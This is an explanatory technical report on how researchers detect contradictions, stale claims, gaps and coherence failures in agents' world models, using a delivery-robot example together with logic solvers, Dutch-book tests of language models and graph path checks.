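# Detecting contradictions and gaps in a learned agent's world model

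## What a world model is and what can be wrong with it

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that represents the agent's surroundings and how they change, either on their own or in response to the agent's actions. Here, an agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that books flights through a website. Agents that learn acquire much of their world model from data, so no one writes it out in one place or proofreads it. It may contain two claims that cannot both be true, include a claim that is no longer true, or lack information the task depends on. Researchers have built checks for these faults, some using tools from logic and databases and others using tools for studying neural networks.

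The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) begins its history with Craik and acknowledges that the field still has no agreed definition. Its own definition covers only compressed models of how the physical world moves from state to state. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats predicting the next state from a given state and action as the core of the notion, and warns that results may not be comparable when they rely on different meanings of the term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) more broadly includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding,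 prediction or decisions. The broad view suits the study of faults better, because a robot's list of open doors can be wrong even though the list by itself predicts nothing. This report therefore uses "world model" to mean whatever an agent holds that represents the state of its surroundings and how that state changes.

### States, actions and observations

The standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. At each moment the world is in some state s, the facts about the surroundings that determine what can happen next. The agent takes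 an action a, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the world ends up in state s′. The agent does not see s′ but receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). A reward function scores each action in each state, which determines which facts matter to the task.

Two places that look alike may call for different turns, so the agent has to remember something of what it has done and seen. In the ideal case it keeps a belief state b, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each step:

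b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row. The third is a recognisable goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; at the end of the row the agent stays put. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for square 4 rises to 0.736, even though it has never observed which square it is in.

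Neural networks seldom carry out this calculation exactly. They compress the history of observations and actions into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the current situation, and many also learn to predict the next vector. Zhu warns against confusing this vector, which is internal to the agent, with the state of the environment; the two need not correspond one to one. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, counts an internal vector as part of a world model only if it summarises something about the external world beyond the current observation, changes over time in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) distinguishes two stages at which a network can fail. It may encode the present wrongly, for instance by giving two different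 colours the same representation, or it may encode the present well but predict what follows badly, for instance by predicting that objects will move in ways that violate the conservation of momentum.

### Where an agent keeps its world model

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts what an agent retains by where it is stored. Some is in the weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and used for every input. Some is in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it runs, which include the latent state. The rest is written memory, which consists of text notes, database records or a graph, stored outside the network in separate units that a person can open and edit. A delivery robot's weights might hold the general fact that doors can be locked, its activations might hold an estimate of its present position, and its written memory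 might be a file of notes about the building it is in.

Where a world model is stored affects how easily its faults can be found and corrected. Written memory is easy to inspect and correct, as *MAPLE* (2026) observes, whereas weights are opaque and latent state is usually lost when a session ends. A fault can also involve two places, as when a note contradicts something the network learned in training. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) find that the world models of current language-model agents are spread across prompts, weights, document stores, tools and controller code. They count a record as part of the world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions, which usefully excludes a log file that the agent never reads.

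### A delivery robot and six claims

A claim can be written simply as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, uses the same structure but calls the relation a "predicate". It represents a set of triples as a graph, with subjects and objects as nodes and relations as arrows. Larger collections of triples are called knowledge graphs.

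Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a mail room and a lab, each behind its own door off a single corridor. At nine in the morning its written memory holds six triples, all of them true:

1. (parcel, is in, mail room)
2. (parcel, has destination, lab)
3. (door A, leads to, mail room)
4. (door B, leads to, lab)
5. (door A, has status, open)
6. (door B, has status, open)

At ten, a clerk misreads a delivery sheet and adds the triple (parcel, is in, lab). The memory now places the parcel in both the mail room and the lab. This is a contradiction only relative to a constraint, a rule about which claims cannot all be true together. Here the rule is that a thing is in at most one room at a time. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan et al., 2020) discusses a graph in which the city of Santiago has two countries, Chile and Cuba. Under a rule that simply counts countries, this is a violation. A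 logical reasoner with the equivalent rule may instead infer that Chile and Cuba are two names for one country, unless it also has the information that they differ. The robot's check likewise needs the information that the mail room and the lab are different rooms.

Suppose the robot has the original six claims in memory, and a caretaker closes door B at half past nine while the robot waits in the mail room. Claim 6 is now a stale entry, one that was true when written but has since become false. It doesn't contradict anything else in memory, so only checking the door again, or a rule that treats old claims about doors as suspect, would reveal the error.

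A gap is harder to see because there is no entry to look at. Suppose door B opens only to a staff badge. The robot's memory contains no claim about badges, so it will plan a route it cannot complete. Hogan and colleagues distinguish several kinds of incompleteness, including missing values for a particular property (such as the status of one door) and real things of some type that the graph leaves out (such as a third door). The missing badge requirement is neither of these, because the robot's memory has no relation for what a door requires. Hogan and colleagues also explain that completeness is hard to measure because it requires comparing the graph with a hypothetical ideal graph that contains everything the real one should. For an agent, the task helps determine what belongs in that ideal graph. The robot's deliveries depend on the badge requirement, for example, but not on the colour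 of door B, which is also missing from its memory.

The remaining fault is a set of claims that is consistent but false. Suppose the installer mixed up the doors on the first day, so that the robot's memory records door A as leading to the lab and door B to the mail room. This breaks no constraint, because each door still leads to one room and each room still has one door, but the robot will go to the wrong room every time. A stale entry that conflicts with nothing else in memory is also consistent and false. It is useful to treat the two separately because a date on each claim helps to find entries that have expired, but not claims that were never true.

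Specialists in data quality make similar distinctions under other names. Hogan and colleagues treat consistency, timeliness, completeness and semantic accuracy as separate dimensions. Their example of semantic inaccuracy is a graph that gives Valparaíso as the capital of Chile because the national congress sits there. The catalogue in Huaman (2026), *Knowledge Graphs Quality Assessment in the Era of LLMs*, has grown to 24 dimensions, including contextual validity, which concerns whether a graph records the conditions (of time, place or situation) under which a statement holds. A bare triple such as claim 6 doesn't record any of these conditions.

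### Consistency and truth

The claims in a set can all be true only if they are consistent, because the actual world never violates a correct constraint. If claims about the same moment together violate a constraint, this proves that at least one of them is false, provided the constraint is correct.

A false world model can still be consistent, as the robot example shows. The parcel may be in the mail room, the corridor or the lab, each of the two doors may be open or closed, and there are two ways to match doors with rooms. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 complete descriptions of the building. All of them are consistent, and 23 are false. More constraints would reduce the number, but ordinary constraints exclude only what is impossible, and most falsehoods are possible.

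Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Less but Sufficient*, found the same limit in an experiment. They built checks for the facts that a language model reads from a knowledge graph before it answers a question. In one test, they replaced the object of a needed fact with a wrong one before their system selected facts. When the system selected the altered fact, the checks almost always missed it because nothing else in the selection contradicted it.

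A world model can also easily be consistent if it represents very little. An empty memory, for example, contains no contradictions. Zhu describes a similar case in neural networks, where a network that maps every history to the same vector can predict its next latent state perfectly, but the vector is useless for any decision. A low count of contradictions therefore means little unless we also know how much the agent's world model covers.

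### The steps of a check, and how each can fail

Checks for these faults use very different methods, but in each one someone extracts claims from the agent, supplies constraints, compares the claims with the constraints and reports the result.

The readout is the step that turns the agent's content into claims that can be checked. It may rely on behaviour alone, with researchers asking the agent questions or altering its situation and recording what it does. Or it may inspect internals, by opening the memory file or by applying a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the world from a network's activations. Upreti and colleagues point out that behavioural measures apply to any system whose full run is visible, whatever its design, while inspecting a network's internal states is the most precise method and the least scalable. The two approaches can give different results.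 If the robot drives to the lab with an empty tray, behaviour alone doesn't show whether its memory places the parcel there or the memory is correct and the planner failed to retrieve the entry. Inspection can reveal a contradiction that doesn't affect behaviour, since a file may contain two clashing entries of which the planner reads only one. Upreti and colleagues also note that when a tool returns something that contradicts the earlier context, a language model may paraphrase the result into agreement. Its answers then look consistent because it failed to revise its world model.

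A faulty readout can create a contradiction that the agent does not hold. In the four-squares example, the belief state after one move puts 0.45 on square 2 and 0.45 on square 4. A readout that lists every location with a probability above 0.4 will output two incompatible claims about where the agent is, although the agent holds a single coherent distribution and is right to be undecided. A readout can also create a contradiction by dropping the times from claims. "The parcel was in the mail room at nine" and "the parcel was in the lab at eleven" are compatible, but without the times, the remaining triples place the parcel in two rooms at once. Conversely, a readout that returns only the top-ranked location will hide a real conflict between two entries. *KGCQual* (Misra et al., 2026) points out that most quality checks on knowledge graphs assume reliable triples, although when software extracts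 the triples from text, the extraction itself is the main source of error.

Constraints can be wrong too, whether they come from people or from rules learned from data. "At most one room at a time" raises a false alarm if the building plan treats the whole north wing as a room and the mail room is inside it. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a planner to search for inconsistent states, which an ordinary planner would discard. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that begins in a consistent state and ends in an inconsistent one. Such a sequence may expose a constraint that is too strong, or a missing deletion or precondition in the rules for actions. For example, the robot's delivery rule is missing a deletion if it adds "the parcel is in the lab" without removing "the parcel is in the mail room", and its rule for passing through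 a door is missing a precondition if it doesn't require the door to be open.

Direct contradictions between two claims are easy to detect, but often a contradiction appears only after some inference. Jwa and colleagues take each fact in turn, combine the other facts into an implied relation between the same two entities, and check whether the two disagree. For example, if one fact makes Sam a parent of Mia and another makes Mia the sister of Sam, the second implies that they are siblings, which contradicts the first. The method works only when other facts also connect the two entities. In the compact sets of facts that their system selected for two benchmarks of human-written questions, this was true of only 2.5 percent of facts between named entities, so the method's coverage, the share of claims on which it can give a result, was tiny.

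The comparison is different for gaps. Jwa and colleagues test whether the answer to a question follows from a set of facts, and call the set sufficient if it does. If claim 4 is deleted from the robot's memory, no route to the lab follows, so the test reveals the gap. The test would not detect the missing badge, because a route still follows from the original six claims.

Finally, the report can mislead by what it leaves out. A flag on the clerk's note and claim 1 means they cannot both be true, but it does not identify which is false, and a robot that always trusted the newer entry would discard the correct claim. The absence of a flag is even more ambiguous, because the check may have compared a claim with others and found agreement, or it may have had nothing to compare the claim with. A report that gives only the number of contradictions does not distinguish these two cases.

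## Checking an agent's stated beliefs against logical rules

The most direct way to learn what an agent claims is to ask it. A researcher asks a language model a series of yes-or-no questions, records each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and looks for sets of answers that cannot all be true. On the simplest definition, a model believes a sentence if it answers "yes" when asked whether the sentence is true. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, also require that the answer stay the same when the question is paraphrased, and that a change to one belief carry over to whatever that belief entails. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, scored under 70 percent on consistency under paraphrase. A check that words each question in only one way may therefore record answers that depend on the wording.

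### Rules and conflicting sets

Most of these checks use four kinds of rule. The table pairs each kind with a set of answers from the delivery robot that breaks it.

| Rule | Form | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | exactly one of p and not-p is true | "Door B is open": yes. "Door B is not open": yes. |
| Implication | if p, then q | "The parcel is in the lab": yes. "The parcel is in the building": no. |
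| Mutual exclusion | p and q are not both true | "The parcel is in the lab": yes. "The parcel is in the mail room": yes. |
| Transitivity | if a is inside b and b is inside c, then a is inside c | "The mail room is inside the north wing": yes. "The north wing is inside the building": yes. "The mail room is inside the building": no. |

Two "no" answers also break the negation rule, but they are harmless under mutual exclusion, because the parcel may be in the corridor. In the transitivity row any two of the three answers are compatible, so a program that compares answers only in pairs will find nothing wrong. (Where the relation is an order, such as "earlier than", the conflict takes the form of a cycle, and graph algorithms are the better tool.)

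A program called a satisfiability solver can find conflicts of any size. It treats each sentence as a variable that is either true or false, and searches for an assignment of truth values that agrees with all the answers and breaks no rule. If no such assignment exists, the answers conflict. To find which of them are involved when there are hundreds, the program leaves out one answer at a time and tests the rest again. If the rest still conflict, it discards that answer; otherwise it puts the answer back. The remaining answers form a minimal conflicting set, which becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. There may be several such sets, and removing answers in a different order can produce a different one. Truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief, keep track of these sets as they run.

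### Repair at the lowest cost

A minimal conflicting set does not determine which belief to give up. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. It stores a question-answering model's answers in a memory outside the network, weights each answer by the model's confidence in it, and gives the rules weights too. A weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) solver then chooses truth values that minimise the total weight of the answers and rules they violate.

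Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.9 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a swallow has no wings", and the rule "birds have wings" has weight 0.8. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. The solver compares four assignments, since a swallow may or may not be a bird and may or may not have wings.

| Bird? | Wings? | Gives up | Cost | Cost if "no wings" has confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
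| yes | yes | "a swallow has no wings" | **0.6** | 0.95 |
| yes | no | "birds have wings" | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| no | no | "a swallow is a bird" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | "a swallow is a bird" and "a swallow has no wings" | 1.5 | 1.85 |

With the original confidences, the repair with the lowest penalty gives up the false belief "a swallow has no wings". If the model's confidence in that belief rises to 0.95, the repair with the lowest penalty breaks the rule instead, and the memory still contains the beliefs that a swallow is a bird and that it has no wings. The solver restores consistency in both cases, but it removes the false belief only if giving up that belief carries the lowest penalty.

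The method worked well on BeliefBank's own test. Kassner and colleagues collected 2,612 rules from two public databases of common-sense facts and word meanings. Of these, 1,836 were implications ("if X is a dog, then X has a tail"), and the rest expressed 388 mutual exclusions, each written as two rules. The questions covered 12,525 simple sentences about 85 animals and plants. They measured consistency as the share of rules that the answers satisfied, counting only rules whose condition the system accepted. A system that denied everything would do very well on this measure, so they added weaker rules in the backward direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog or a cat or ...", to discourage this.

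By the end of the test, the model's raw answers were 72.5 percent consistent, with an F1 score of 69.3. F1 combines the share of true sentences that the model accepted with the share of accepted sentences that were true. The solver raised consistency to 96.0 percent and F1 to 85.8. Most of the model's errors were false "yes" answers, including one to the sentence "a poodle is a bathroom", and exclusion rules are well suited to catching these. For example, the model accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting the first claim would have conflicted with several other beliefs, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected the second. The solver can also overturn a correct answer when enough weak rules count against it. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also accepted that rats have tails and catch mice. Weak backward rules, which infer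 what an animal is from properties like these, together led the solver to conclude that a rat is a cat.

The gain in accuracy warrants some caution. People labelled only the sentences that no other sentence implied, and the remaining labels followed from the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforced. Making answers fit those rules was therefore likely to make them match the labels too.

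BeliefBank also depended on somebody having written the rules. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had a language model produce them. Their system, REFLEX, turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement and asks the model for premises that would together imply it. It then asks whether the model accepts each premise, and whether it accepts that the premises imply the statement. REFLEX repeats this for the premises themselves, down to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true, and a rule that one option must be chosen and preferably no more than one. The result is a belief graph, in which statements and rules are both nodes and each node carries a confidence. The graphs had more than 350 nodes per question on average. (Hase and colleagues use the same term for something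 else, a graph in which an arrow from one belief to another records that editing the first changed the second.)

A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of statements to flip and rules to discard that has the lowest total penalty. In one example, the model was asked about each animal separately and accepted that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, with more confidence about spiders. The graph showed that the model also accepted the opposite claim about spiders, and the repair left giraffes as the answer. These were the overall results on three sets of science questions, in percent.

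| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. Its results may differ from BeliefBank's because people had vetted BeliefBank's rules, whereas in REFLEX one model supplied both the beliefs and the rules used to correct them. The errors fit this explanation. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 percent, an important rule was missing. In about 30 percent, the solver failed to correct a false belief because the model held it with high confidence or the evidence against it was weak. In one of these cases, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs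 can always provide fresh water, so the solver flipped a correct belief about deltas to a false one. In about 10 percent of the questions, the rule itself was bad. For example, the model inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal.

### Degrees of belief and Dutch books

A yes-or-no answer omits much of the information a model can provide about its uncertainty. If the readout returns probabilities instead, the logical rules become equations and inequalities. The probabilities of A and not-A must add up to one. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. Probabilities that satisfy all such conditions are called coherent.

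The classic argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5, and treats these as fair prices. It will pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is false. The tickets cost 1.20 in total and exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, a bettor could guarantee the agent a loss by buying both tickets from it instead.

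The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when its probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem as a measuring instrument. Given stated probabilities pᵢ for events Eᵢ, they look for stakes bᵢ that yield the largest guaranteed profit against the model:

profit = max over b, with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ)

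Here Eᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite, and a linear program finds the best bets. The largest guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. In the example above, the best stakes are half a unit against A and half a unit against not-A, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the stated value.

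Calculating this does not require knowing how events turn out, which is the method's main advantage. Like all consistency checks, though, it cannot detect false beliefs that are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

### Tests of language models against the rules

The negation rule is the easiest to test, and the results already depend on how researchers read the probabilities out. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. They took 160 items from two public datasets, each with three labels of which exactly one applies, and asked in separate requests whether a label was X and whether it was not X. Over 480 such pairs, Jev's two probabilities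 missed a sum of one by 0.064 on average. Repeating identical requests accounted for only about 0.013. Qwen missed by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the first word of its answer, and by 0.122 when they had it write the probability out. The direction changed as well: the first-word readout leaned towards "no" and rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, while the written probabilities leaned towards "yes". A large part of the measured incoherence thus belongs to the readout. (Contrast-consistent search applies the same negation rule to a network's activations instead of its answers.)

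A model can satisfy one rule and violate another. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. This error was larger than in the negation pairs because a slight excess for each label is added three times. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for five language models. The models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 0 to 10 percent of cases, but reversed the expected order in 28 to 33 percent of cases on a test of monotonicity, which requires a probability to move in one direction as some quantity grows. The monotonicity rule does not follow from the axioms of probability unless the events are nested, so a failure on this test may partly reflect disagreement with the rule.

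Andrews and Sarkar test a whole system of related events at once. They gave 15 models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four ranges generate 14 non-trivial events. They asked each question in a fresh session with no access to the other answers. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of this. The profit was higher when the questions linked two stocks or several days, even with the number of questions held fixed.

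Irrelevant remarks by the user, such as that their phone battery was at 70 percent, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and the worst remark raised the profit by an order of magnitude. When one request contained all 14 questions, incoherence nearly vanished, so the model can evidently make its answers consistent when it answers the questions together. Asking them together may help the model reason, or it may only hide a conflict that would return if the questions were asked on different days. Separate sessions are the better test for an agent that has to use its beliefs at different times.

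Some incoherence is only instability in a model's answers, and a check should separate it from the rest. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this with the law of total probability. Suppose a model says that a news source is careful with probability 0.6, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The probability that the report is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so the model is incoherent if it answers 0.85 when asked directly. Potash asked seven models the component questions in separate calls and gave them records from which they had to infer, for instance, how careful a source was. He measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half.

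GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26, but for different reasons. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them. The persistent part for GLM was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, so averaging several answers would remove most of its gap. Averaging would not help Gemini, whose persistent part was 0.28. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either across models or within a single model.

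Potash's questions had known answers, so he could also test whether incoherence is a sign of error. Within every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the figure built from the components went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But the gap does not show which estimate is wrong. When Gemini was incoherent, its direct answer was usually the worse one, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was on average closer to the truth. Always using the figure built from the components would therefore make Gemini more accurate but the other two models less accurate.

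*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest failures, in a test of 12 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The test takes a model's probability for the next word, such as "dog" or "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a", and rescales it to estimate how likely the word is to be an acceptable continuation. It then computes the probability that a rule holds, assuming the estimates are independent. With 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal", the rule "if it is a dog, it is a mammal" holds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. This counts as a failure because two coin tosses would satisfy the rule with probability 0.75, since only one of the four combinations breaks it. On the negation rule, the models beat chance in only 16 to 23 percent of examples. On implication,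 larger models did worse, with the share falling from 79.7 percent for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45.2 percent for the largest.

This is less damning than it sounds. A model scores below 0.75 on an implication only if it gives the narrower claim a higher probability than the broader one. Such probabilities are incoherent as claims about the world, but they are sensible as predictions of the next word, because people more often call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. Larger models may have learned this pattern of usage better. The rescaling is meant to correct for such effects, but it probably doesn't remove them entirely. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that the larger models are worse reasoners.

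### Handing written beliefs to a solver

Some agents write their beliefs down before they act, which removes the need for a questionnaire. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, check such notes with answer set programming. In this style of programming a person writes facts and rules, and a solver looks for an "answer set", a collection of conclusions that the rules support and that breaks no constraint. After the clerk's mistake, the delivery robot's memory would contain these lines:

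```
in(parcel, mail_room).
in(parcel, lab).
:- in(X, R1), in(X, R2), R1 != R2.
```

The last line forbids anything to be in two different rooms. No answer set exists, so the program is inconsistent.

In the experiment, three agents carried food, medicine and security supplies between the districts of a simulated city. Each agent wrote down its beliefs about the situation, and the system translated the text into a program for the solver Clingo. When Clingo found an inconsistency, the system searched for the minimal set of statements responsible, and a language model explained the conflict to the agent in plain English. The agent had up to three attempts to produce consistent beliefs.

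The benefits were mixed. ChatGPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the check. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo did better when it wrote down both its beliefs and its expectations of the other agents, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with both than with the expectations alone. The agents that wrote down beliefs always had them checked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the solver from that of writing beliefs down. Kostka and Chudziak report that the check prevented some logical errors, but that the agents' vague language limited its value.

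### Errors that the translation introduces

They do not report how often the translation was wrong. This matters because the translation is part of the readout. The sentence "only staff can open door B" means that anyone who can open the door is a member of staff, but a translator might reverse the implication and produce the rule that every member of staff can open it. If the memory also records that Kim, a staff member with an expired badge, cannot open the door, the solver will report a contradiction between two compatible beliefs. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the reversed implication among the standard translation errors, along with wrong negations and confusion between "some" and "all". When a text has several sentences, translators also omit statements, invent new ones and introduce contradictions.

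There is no single figure for how often translation errors occur. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the best model's solver code contained errors in roughly 25.5 percent of cases. Most were mismatched types, with some faulty syntax. A solver normally won't run such code, so these errors reduce the coverage of the check but do not create false alarms. Translations that run but have the wrong meaning are more dangerous, which is why *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports separately how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which concerns proofs about computer programs, describes false alarms in which the translator turns a correct step of reasoning into an invalid formula and the feedback then identifies the reasoning as wrong. The translator also sometimes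 leaves out a condition that an earlier step had established.

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) found that accuracy in translating sentences into logical formulas drops sharply on two sets of problems with varied wording and partly implicit logic. Translation errors were a major source of the reasoning failures on those problems. An agent's notes to itself surely resemble these problems more than they resemble textbook exercises. One remedy is to translate every sentence twice. *FOL-Proof* (2026) produces a second set of formulas from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, using fixed rules instead of a language model, and has a solver test whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. This catches a reversed implication, but it cannot help if the sentence itself poorly expressed what the agent would act on.

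### Sequences of actions that end in a contradiction

An agent's beliefs may be consistent now but contain a fault that appears only after it acts. The planner in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* searches for such faults by starting from a user-chosen contradiction and working backwards to find actions that would cause it, and earlier actions that would make those possible. This backward search ignores everything that actions delete, which reduces the computation needed but lets through sequences that would not work. The planner therefore simulates each candidate sequence forwards with a logical reasoner, one action at a time. It accepts a sequence only if every action takes effect, every state before the last is consistent, and the last state contains the chosen contradiction.

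Suppose the delivery robot's model has a constraint that nothing can stand in a doorway while the door is closed, and an action "enter doorway B" whose only precondition is that the robot is in the corridor. The starting state, with the robot in the corridor and the door open, is consistent, so no question about that state would reveal the error. But a planner given the goal of putting the robot in a closed doorway finds a plan in which the caretaker closes door B and the robot then enters the doorway. The second action should have been impossible, and it is missing the precondition that the door must be open.

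A search of this kind that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the planner only considers sequences up to a certain length and may miss some of those. The reasoner can also make mistakes. When the same study tested reasoners in a mode that updates earlier results instead of starting over, they answered some checks wrongly after a fact had disappeared from the graph.

### The cost of checking consistency

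Deciding whether a set of propositional sentences is consistent is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a given assignment of truth values satisfies every sentence, but no known algorithm can find such an assignment, or show that none exists, in polynomial time for every set. Trying every assignment is infeasible even for a moderate number of statements, since 350 independent statements have 2³⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵, possible assignments. Practical solvers rule out large groups of assignments at once, and REFLEX could solve its repair problems exactly.

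If every rule links only two claims, as BeliefBank's forward rules do, an algorithm can check consistency in linear time, but finding the repair with the lowest total penalty is still NP-hard. For probabilities, a linear program can check consistency in time polynomial in the number of outcomes it has to distinguish, but that number grows quickly. Four ranges of stock returns over four days give 4⁴ = 256 outcomes, and n logically independent events give 2ⁿ. Testing fewer events takes less computation, but it can only lower the measured incoherence, because adding an event never reduces the guaranteed profit.

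Checking consistency takes even longer in more expressive languages. The planner that searches for contradictory action sequences uses SROIQ, a description logic that underlies a standard language for knowledge on the web. Rules in SROIQ can refer to all members of a class or to unnamed things. Checking consistency in SROIQ is complete for the class 2NEXPTIME, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially even for a machine that could guess the right steps. Planning with a bound on length is at least as hard. Most real knowledge graphs are far from the worst case, but the planner runs many checks for each candidate sequence, so even moderately slow checks soon limit how far ahead it can search.

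## Contradictions along paths and around cycles in a graph

A satisfiability solver can find conflicts of any size among yes-or-no claims, but the search can take exponential time. Many of an agent's claims are simpler and relate just two things, such as a parent and a child or an earlier event and a later one. In a graph of such claims, some contradictions correspond to paths and cycles, which fast algorithms can find.

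A graph might contain three claims: Ana is the mother of Ben, Ben is the father of Cleo, and Cleo is the mother of Ana. Any two could be true, but all three together would make each person their own great-grandparent. *MemGraphRAG* (2026), a memory system run by several language-model agents, could easily miss such a conflict. It prompts a model to check whether a target triple conflicts with any triple in a list of related ones, and no two of these claims conflict. The prompt mentions cycles, but its example has only two claims (A is the father of B, and B is the father of A). A model might still notice a longer cycle.

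### Composing relations along a path

Composition combines two relations that meet at a node to infer how the nodes at either end are related. If Ana is the mother of Ben and Ben is the father of Cleo, then Ana is Cleo's grandmother, which contradicts the third claim, that Cleo is Ana's mother. Some compositions allow several relations, and the path then rules out only the others. For example, the child of a person's parent may be a sibling or that same person.

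A program therefore needs another path between Cleo and Ana to test the claim that Cleo is the mother of Ana. If there is none, deleting the claim splits the graph into two unconnected parts, one with Cleo and one with Ana. As long as each part is consistent by itself, composition cannot exclude any relation between the two. A path check can thus test a claim only if the claim lies on a cycle, so that a second path joins the same two entities. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter here, because a program can read "mother of" backwards as "child of".

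A second path is necessary for detecting a contradiction, but not sufficient. The delivery robot's original six claims form a cycle from the parcel to the mail room, door A, the value "open", door B, the lab and back to the parcel, so every claim has a second path. These paths are useless because both doors being open implies nothing about the rooms behind them.

A rule about a single entity can detect a contradiction without comparing two paths. Jwa and colleagues treat a relation as single-valued if at least 99 percent of its subjects in the graph have only one object, as with place of birth. A second object then counts as a contradiction. Such a rule catches the clerk's note, which gives the parcel a second location.

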